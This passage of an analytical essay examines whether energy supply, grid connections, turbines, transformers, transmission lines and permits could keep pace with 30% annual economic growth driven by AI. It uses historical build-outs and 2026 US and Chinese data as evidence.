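Smil has extended the argument to AI. Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, a summary of a webinar with him, says data centres may need about 100 gigawatts of extra power worldwide within a few years and calls this expansion almost unprecedented. Smil thinks headlines about AI will not speed up an energy system that takes decades to change.

A hundred gigawatts is less unusual than this suggests. World electricity demand grew by about 3% in 2025, or roughly 95 gigawatts of average power. Smil's concern is stronger where data centres cluster. He also notes that China has expanded its power supply much faster than the United States.

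In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, its economist Samuel Hammond says he would "struggle to imagine annual GDP growth ever reaching 30% on a sustained basis". He points out that even poor countries catching up with rich ones have never doubled their output every two to three years. He also quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that today's economy could not simply be scaled up 30-fold because the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using".

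Morris was talking about a century of growth at 3.5% a year. At 30%, the economy would be 30 times larger in 13 years. But Morris's remark concerns only the resources in use now, so it is an argument for switching to others. Hammond gives no figures on energy, and his main objections are economic. He expects research to yield less as more AI researchers join, and he doubts that people would want to buy so much output.

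### Build-outs that came close to 30% a year

Individual energy sources have grown much faster than total supply. The table gives rounded figures for some of the fastest large cases, and its last column gives the growth of the whole supply that each source was part of.

| Build-out | Period | Growth of the source per year | Share of the whole supply | Growth of the whole supply per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
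| Chinese solar power | 2015–2025 | 40% | 1% to 11% of Chinese electricity | 6% |
| French nuclear power | 1977–1987 | 31% | 9% to 70% of French electricity | 6% |
| US shale gas | 2007–2019 | 28% | 7% to 75% of US gas | 5% |
| World solar power | 2015–2025 | 27% | 1% to 8% of world electricity | 3% |
| Chinese electricity | 2000–2010 | 12% | All Chinese electricity | 12% |
| World oil | 1960–1970 | 8% | 31% to 43% of world energy | 5% |

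**French nuclear power.** France decided on a rapid nuclear programme in 1974, after oil prices jumped, and its state-owned utility ordered reactors of a few standard designs. Nuclear output hardly rose until 1977, because the reactors took five years or more to build. It then grew from about 18 to 265 terawatt-hours a year within a decade. The programme slowed because planners had overestimated demand. By the mid-1980s France had more reactors than it needed, exported the surplus electricity and cut its orders from about six reactors a year to one.

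**US shale gas.** Shale gas comes from rock so dense that drillers have to fracture it to release the gas. Output grew by about 50% a year from 2007 to 2012 and about 14% a year from 2012 to 2019. Drillers produced so much gas that the American price fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012. Many drillers moved their rigs to oil, which paid better.

**World oil.** Oil grew more slowly, by 8% a year in the 1960s, but it already supplied almost a third of the world's energy when the decade began. Producing countries ended the boom by raising prices. According to Smil, the price of a barrel went from $1.90 in 1972 to $35.70 in 1980. Oil use grew by 3% a year in the 1970s and hardly at all in the 1980s.

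**Chinese electricity.** China is the best precedent for explosive growth because its entire electricity supply grew quickly when it was already the world's second-largest producer. Annual output rose from about 1,360 terawatt-hours in 2000 to 4,200 in 2010 and about 10,600 in 2025. Smil says China added almost 300 gigawatts of new coal plants between 2001 and 2010. That is probably too low, since official totals for fuel-burning plants rose by more than 450 gigawatts. Growth slowed to about 6% a year after 2010 as the construction boom faded and heavy industry expanded more slowly.

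Growth in China's electricity output is now slower still. *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), a report from the Emirati news agency WAM, puts generating capacity in October 2026 at 10.9% above a year earlier. But the average plant ran 8% fewer hours over the first ten months of the year, so output, and with it electricity use, probably grew by only about 2%.

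### Solar power to 2026

China installed a record of nearly 317 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, up from 277 in 2024. TaiyangNews' *China Solar Demand Significantly Down in First 2 Months* (2026) attributes part of this to a rush to secure fixed payments before China switched to market prices. The new pricing took effect in June 2025, and Bernreuter Research's *Hidden positive trend behind the weak solar demand in China* (2026) reports that installations have fallen drastically since.

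China added 110.8 gigawatts of solar capacity from January to September 2026, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) puts the total through October at about 123.7 gigawatts, roughly half the figure for the same months of 2025. It was also below the 142.6 gigawatts that PV Tech's *China shatters records with 142.6GW of PV from January to October* reported for those months of 2023. The comparison with 2025 exaggerates the fall because the earlier rush inflated that year's total. Installations in October 2026 were 2% higher than the 12.6 gigawatts that OPIS's *China's October Solar Installation Slowdown Raises Inventory Pressures* (2025) gives for October 2025.

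China's total solar capacity was 1.33 TW in October 2026, 16% higher than a year before, after growing by about 36% in 2025. Caixin Global's *China's New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time in Seven Years* (2026) gives a forecast of 180 to 240 GW of new capacity for 2026. To reach 180 GW, China would have to install 56 GW in November and December. It installed about 64 GW in those months of 2025, so the low end is within reach.

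China's solar factories have plenty of spare capacity. Industry estimates put their capacity at more than 1,000 gigawatts of finished panels a year. In the first half of 2026 they made 201 gigawatts, 35% less than a year earlier, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA: China's H1 2026 Solar PV Installations Drop 66% YoY* (2026). They were therefore running at about 40% of capacity. Exports grew during those months but did not make up for the lost sales at home. Caixin Global reports that between 2021 and 2025 panel prices fell by 62%, and the price of polysilicon, the purified raw material, fell by 76%.

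The slowdown in China is large enough to stall the world market. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects the world to install 648 gigawatts in 2026, 0.7% less than in 2025, according to Caixin Global. The world had roughly 2,900 gigawatts of panels at the end of 2025, so this would increase total capacity by about 22%. TaiyangNews' *CPIA: China Solar Installations To Dip In 2026 Before Resuming Growth* (2026) reports that China's solar industry association forecasts 881 to 1,044 gigawatts of new installations worldwide in 2030, up from 580 in 2025, which is growth of 9% to 12% a year. The association measures the power that reaches the grid, so its 2025 figure is lower than BloombergNEF's.

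### A small source and the whole supply

Solar power can grow by 30% a year without adding much to the world's energy, because it started from a small base. A source's contribution to the growth of total supply is its share of the total multiplied by its growth rate. Solar supplied about 7% of world electricity in 2024 and its output grew by 29% in 2025, so it raised total electricity supply by about 2%.

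If solar alone had to raise the world's electricity supply by 30% next year, its output would have to grow from about 2,700 to 12,300 terawatt-hours, a 4.6-fold increase. If solar instead kept growing by 30% a year while every other source stayed constant, it would take nine years to supply half of all electricity. Total supply would grow by an average of about 7% a year over that period, and by the end solar would be adding 15% a year to the total.

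Many of the fast-growing sources in the table also grew partly by replacing existing ones. French reactors replaced oil-fired power stations, so French electricity as a whole grew by only 6% a year while nuclear output grew by 31%. Shale gas replaced gas from older kinds of wells. In an economy growing at 30% a year, a new source could still replace older ones for a while, but the total energy supply would have to grow about as fast as the economy, less any gains in efficiency.

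China's spare factory capacity would not close the gap. Making and installing 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year would add about 0.1 TW of average power each year, or 3% of the world's electricity. Growth of 30% would take about ten times as much in the first year alone. By industry estimates, China's module capacity grew almost fivefold between 2020 and 2024, or nearly 50% a year. If that pace could continue, capacity would grow tenfold in about six years, but using the panels would also require land, batteries and grid connections.

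### Whether demand set the pace

The usual reply is that slow growth in demand and a shortage of workers limited past build-outs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls human labour the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, and predicts that the rewards for expanding power supply would be large enough to put governments under pressure to remove regulatory barriers. Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth implicitly assume that full automation will not happen, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics".

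Much of the record supports this reply's point about demand. According to Our World in Data, world energy use has fallen only in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020 in more than half a century. Each time the cause was a recession, high prices or a pandemic, not a physical inability to produce more. France stopped ordering reactors because it had too many, shale drillers cut back when prices collapsed, and Chinese solar factories now stand idle. According to Fundación Bankinter, Smil himself sees no global shortage of energy and notes that China bought all the oil and gas it needed for its industrial boom.

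High prices alone, however, have not produced fast growth in supply. When oil prices rose almost twentyfold between 1972 and 1980, consumers responded mainly by using less, and the growth of world energy use slowed. France built nuclear reactors as an alternative, but those it ordered in 1974 produced little power until about 1980. The oil shocks are an imperfect comparison for explosive growth because they made buyers poorer, whereas a booming economy would have more money to spend on energy every year.

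China's electricity shortage in the early 2000s is a better test. Factories opened faster than utilities could supply them, and by 2004 most provinces were rationing electricity. China had plenty of workers, invested about 40% of its output, and had a government that wanted the plants built. Under those conditions, electricity output grew by up to about 15% a year, and generating capacity grew by about 20% in 2006, the fastest year. The shortage was largely over by 2007.

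This suggests that the 2% average is a poor guide to how fast supply can grow when buyers urgently need more. China's record is still well short of 30%, but China had no robots that could run construction sites without people. On the other hand, like Japan and South Korea before it, China could import oil, ore and specialised equipment from countries that were growing slowly. Even with cheap labour, a Chinese coal plant took two to three years to build, and its turbines and boilers came from a few manufacturers that had to expand first.

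## Permits, grid connections and equipment shortages

China's government ended its power shortage by ordering new power stations and financing many of them. The American boom in AI data centres depends instead on private firms, which will pay almost any price for electricity but need manufacturers, regulators and local residents to cooperate. A data centre full of AI chips costs more than $40 billion per gigawatt. A gas plant to power it costs about $2.5 billion at the prices Lazard found for plants due after 2028, so doubling the price of the plant would add only about 6% to the combined cost.

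In *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, the data company Enverus expected about 95 gigawatts of new American plants to start up in 2026, nearly double the 2025 total. That is 7% of the country's installed capacity, although much of it is probably solar panels and batteries, which on average deliver far less than their rated capacity. Expanding capacity by 30% in a year would take about 400 gigawatts.

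### How an American power plant gets connected

A plant cannot sell power until the company that runs the local grid agrees to connect it. In most of the country the process has six steps.

1. The developer files a request, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land. The request joins the interconnection queue.
2. Engineers simulate the grid with the new plant running, to find the lines and transformers it would overload. Most operators now study requests in groups and divide the cost of upgrades among them.
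3. A more detailed study designs and prices the equipment. If a developer drops out, engineers may have to redo the work for the others.
4. The developer and the grid company sign an interconnection agreement, which settles who pays for what.
5. The developer lines up a buyer for the power, loans, permits and equipment, and builds the plant. The utility builds the upgrades.
6. The plant passes its tests and starts selling power.

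Seel (2025) notes in a talk that regulators designed this process in 2003 for fewer, larger plants. It now takes more than twice as long as it did then. The table gives median times in months from *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of American grid connection queues.

| Plants that opened in | Request to operation | Agreement to operation |
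|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 22 | 11 |
| 2015 | 36 | 19 |
| 2024 | 55 | 35 |

The second column comes from a smaller sample, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, about 24 of the 33 extra months seem to fall after the developer signs an agreement. This is surprising, given how much of the public argument is about the studies. Solar plants in California have typically needed more than four years after signing, which Rand and colleagues attribute mostly to power-sale contracts, permits and unfinished transmission lines. Crews can build a solar farm in 12 to 18 months, so construction probably takes less than a third of the total.

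The American Public Power Association reported in July that the 2026 edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* lists 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage in grid connection queues at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 two years earlier. Grid operators in California, Texas and much of the Midwest and Great Plains signed record volumes of connection agreements. But the median wait for an agreement was well over three years, and the wait to start operating passed five. Some of the decline in the queues is also bad for supply. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* links the withdrawals of late 2025 partly to a tax law that cut support for wind and solar power.

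Most of the capacity in the US grid connection queue will never be built. Of the capacity for which developers requested connections between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. If 13% of today's queue were built, it would add about 270 gigawatts. This is a low estimate, because the weakest requests have already dropped out and 536 gigawatts have at least a draft connection agreement. But even if developers built 500 gigawatts within five years, US capacity would grow by less than 7% a year.

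Power plants connect to the grid faster in Texas, where the operator, ERCOT, does not first require upgrades to the wider network and instead orders plants to cut output when lines are crowded. Connection agreements there took 23 months on average, compared with about 35 elsewhere, and 22% of the capacity requested up to 2019 has opened, the highest share in the country. The drawback is that Texas plants sometimes cannot sell their power, but this would probably be acceptable in an economy that needed new plants quickly.

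### Waiting in line compared with waiting for steel

Five years in a grid-connection queue slows growth less than five years of construction, because a developer in the queue has mostly paid for leases and deposits, not steel and machines. A fast-growing economy could file its requests early, but with a five-year wait and 30% annual growth, it would have to request 3.7 times as much new capacity as it is opening now.

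Early filing encourages speculative requests, though. In Texas, the separate queue for large power users, such as data centres, stands at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026). The chairman of the state's utility commission said "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires applicants to prove control of a site, pay for most of the upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. Meanwhile, engineers have to study projects that mostly won't be built, which delays the real ones.

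### Turbines and transformers

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have more orders than they can fill soon. GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations at the end of June 2026, up from 100 gigawatts three months earlier. It was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October it expected to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract (dpa-AFX, *KI-Stromhunger*). Siemens Energy has a backlog of near 70 gigawatts, with waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

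GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt for gas turbines to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews. At the end of 2025 the company planned to raise output by only 9.5% a year, from about 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 24 in 2028. In the first nine months of 2026 it signed contracts for 52 gigawatts, more than three times what it could build in that time. Only about 20% of its gas customers are data-centre operators, so they are partly paying for a place in line ahead of other customers' power stations.

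Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also in short supply. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and at 144 weeks for the kind that links a power plant to the grid. Manufacturers design many of them individually, and workers wind much of the copper by hand. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, or about 11% a year. To keep pace with 30% annual growth, it would have to nearly triple capacity over the same period.

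There is evidence both that the factories can't expand faster and that their owners don't want to. Turbine blades have to survive gas hotter than their melting point, and few foundries can cast them. But Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third big maker, said in 2025 that it would double its turbine capacity in two years, which is 41% a year, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, planned to double its factory output by the end of 2026. So a manufacturer that is confident of demand can plan to grow faster than 30% a year, at least for one doubling.

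Siemens Energy is more cautious. Its orders in the last financial year were worth about €68 billion and its revenue was €44.2 billion. Käckenhoff and Steitz (2026) report in *Siemens Energy beglückt Anleger mit mehr Dividende und Aktienrückkauf* that it nevertheless aims for revenue growth of 12% to 14% a year to 2030, share buybacks of up to €9 billion, and a profit margin that rises from 14–16% in 2027 to 20–22% in 2030. GE Vernova's finance chief attributes higher margins partly to favourable prices and discipline in accepting orders.

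Turbine makers have reasons to expand cautiously. American companies built around 200 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2005, then orders collapsed and left manufacturers with idle factories. A new turbine factory takes decades to pay off, and nobody knows whether data centres will still want this much power in 2035. My guess is that caution slows expansion at least as much as engineering constraints do, but I can't confirm this from company accounts.

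### Transmission lines, and how China differs

A long power line crosses the land of many people, any of whom may object. SunZia, an 885-kilometre line from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme American case of delay. Its developers proposed it in 2006, and the federal government approved a route in 2015. The developers then changed the route after objections, including concerns about a missile range, and received a second approval in 2023. Construction then took only two to three years.

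China's Baihetan–Jiangsu line is more than twice as long, at about 2,080 kilometres, and carries more than twice the power. Construction started in December 2020 and the line opened in July 2022. Chinese crews built faster, but the larger time difference came before construction. The whole project took about four years from 2018, when the national energy regulator put the line on a priority list. A state-owned company planned, owned and built it, and local governments handled the land.

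China's speed has drawbacks. Residents have less power to stop a line, and officials who approve projects quickly can approve the wrong ones. China also still wastes some wind and solar power because it has added plants faster than lines and storage. But its example shows that the physical work on a long line takes about two years with existing technology, and that law and politics account for most of the ten or 17 years a line can take in the United States.

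### Electricians

The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 80,000 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave. If electrical work grew by 30% in a year, contractors would need about 240,000 more electricians that year. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, so data centres can attract workers from other projects by raising local wages, but this adds few electricians to the total.

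Robots would address the shortage of electricians more directly than the other shortages, but electrical work is one of the harder jobs for them because it is done in cramped places that differ from one building to the next. Builders already move some of the work into factories by ordering prewired electrical rooms. State licensing rules would still matter, because most states require a licensed person to do or supervise the work.

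### Ways round the queue

Data-centre companies have mostly responded to grid delays by bringing their own power. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to already have a power supply and a customer. His examples include a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection, and the Stargate campus in Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings by September 2026. Epoch AI calculates that these six buildings can use 618 megawatts.

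Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis for about a year before the county granted a permit in July 2025. The permit covered 15 of them, with a combined output of 247 megawatts. County officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit. Small turbines like these are quicker to get than large ones, but they burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

Projects that generate their own power on site avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they have to wait for turbines and still need an air-pollution permit. A simpler option is to reuse an existing grid connection. The main example in Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, a summary of an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, is the planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft has agreed to buy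 the power from the reactor, which is rated at about 835 megawatts. There are few idle reactors to restart, so this approach can add only limited capacity.

Flexible demand could help more. Grids have spare capacity in all but a few hours of the year, so a data centre that can cut its use in those hours, or switch to batteries, needs fewer new plants and lines. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take about 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over a year. That is almost as much as the capacity of all the plants Enverus expected in 2026, and it would require some batteries and a little lost computing. An economy can make this gain only once, because the new load uses up the spare capacity.

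### Federal rules on large loads

The United States has no single authority that can decide who gets power first. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, while states control local service and decide where companies may build. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order did less than the Trump administration wanted. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that one commissioner said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

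PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, expects a power shortfall from 2027. In an emergency, it wanted to cut off large new users first unless they had arranged matching generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). It did allow a registry of large users. One commissioner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but thought that states had to make that rule (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

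Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals the operators filed in November. New England would require large users that want guaranteed service to bring new supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers the Great Plains, would offer a cheaper service that drops to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. PJM would let users connect sooner if they can cut their consumption within five minutes of an order. A first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it.

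PJM also wants to study new plants and new users together in a single 12-month process, which it wrote in its filing "should be twice as fast as the current process". Much of the gain comes from dropping repeated studies, so better rules contribute more than faster computers. But the first window for applications would open in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. If everything went to plan, the first results would arrive in late 2028, about two and a half years after FERC's order, which is long enough for an economy growing at 30% a year to almost double.

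Makholm and Olive doubt that FERC's approach will work. They argue that the grid operators have their own interests at stake, and that American utility law was not designed for customers this large and risky. They expect developers to keep choosing whichever states and workarounds suit them.

### The Texas pause

Texas had been the easiest of those choices. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's regulators to audit every data centre seeking to join the grid, and halted approvals until they finished, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. About 300 large projects faced delay, but the order left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits and told the utility commission to make data centres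 pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*. The extended halt formally covered projects with their own gas plants too, but within days, Kern writes, the environmental agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects that would supply data centres.

Abbott lost the November election. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before the audit's findings came out, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). She can probably extend a pause on her own, but ending tax breaks or giving towns a veto would likely need votes in a Senate that Republicans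 still control (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). She has also said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).

The eight-week freeze on permits was short compared with a five-year queue, but it matters because it happened in Texas. The state has cheap gas and land and the country's fastest grid connections, and its governor was still praising the industry in November 2025. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own area. In Abilene, sales-tax revenue was 34% higher than the previous year, but rents rose by nearly 50%. In *China, America’s Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, a post that opposes such limits, the Institute for Energy Research says the governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia have also called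 for pauses.

### Which delays machines could shorten

The table sorts the delays by their main cause. The lengths are recent American figures, and the last two columns are judgements.

| Delay | Recent length | Main cause | What AI and robots could shorten | What would need new rules or consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection studies | Over 3 years | Legal process, speculative requests | Simulations and paperwork | Order of study, deposits, comment periods |
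| Agreement to operation | About 3 years | Investor caution, physical work | Construction | Local permits |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years | Factory capacity, investor caution | Casting, machining, assembly | Little |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | Factory capacity | Design, winding, assembly | Little |
| Long transmission line | 7 to 17 years | Legal process | Surveys, applications, construction | Landowners' and agencies' consent |
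| Training an electrician | 4 to 5 years | Physical work | Wiring, first in factories | Licensing |
| Texas permit freeze | 8 weeks | Politics | Nothing | All of it |

Some legal delay is useful. Connection studies exist because a badly placed power plant or a very large user can black out a region, and PJM is now asking for rules to prevent a repeat of an incident involving large computing sites on 22 July 2026. Grid operators already use automation and AI software for parts of these studies, and AI could do a whole study in hours. The remaining delay would be the time people want to read the result and object to it, which more computing would not shorten.

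### A passing shortage

On the optimistic reading, the data-centre boom surprised an industry that had seen almost no growth in demand for 15 years, and high prices are already correcting the shortage. Plant openings were on course to nearly double in 2026. Gas projects in the queues grew by 86% in 2025, grid operators signed record numbers of connection agreements, and at least two equipment makers planned to double their output within about two years. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, told reporters after the midterm elections that he saw no greater headwind for American data centres, according to dpa's *4,1 Milliarden*, though his company sells turbines and has an interest in the boom continuing. On this view, American waiting times are a choice that a country could change if it wanted growth badly enough, since Texas can sign connection agreements in two years and China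 can build a long transmission line in 19 months.

### A lasting brake

PJM's auctions, which pay plants to be available in a future year, are a discouraging test of that view. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 the next year and about $330 the year after. Even so, the December 2025 auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's reliability target. The price would have gone higher, but PJM had agreed to a cap after complaints from state governors. Politicians are unlikely to let electricity bills rise without limit, so the people who build power stations never receive the full "almost any price" that data centres would pay.

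Opposition has also grown with the industry. PJM expects peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. That growth was enough to make data centres an election issue in several states, although total electricity use is growing by only 2% or 3% a year. Explosive growth would put factories, mines and power lines near many more people. It would also produce far more money to compensate them, but we don't know how many would accept it.

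I find the optimistic view more convincing for equipment than for permits. Manufacturers can build more factories if they expect demand to last, and robots would help them do it. But they also have to expand fast enough. A turbine industry that expands by 10% a year can catch up with electricity demand that grows by 3%. If demand grew by 30% a year instead, after five years demand would have increased 3.7-fold and the industry's output only 1.6-fold.
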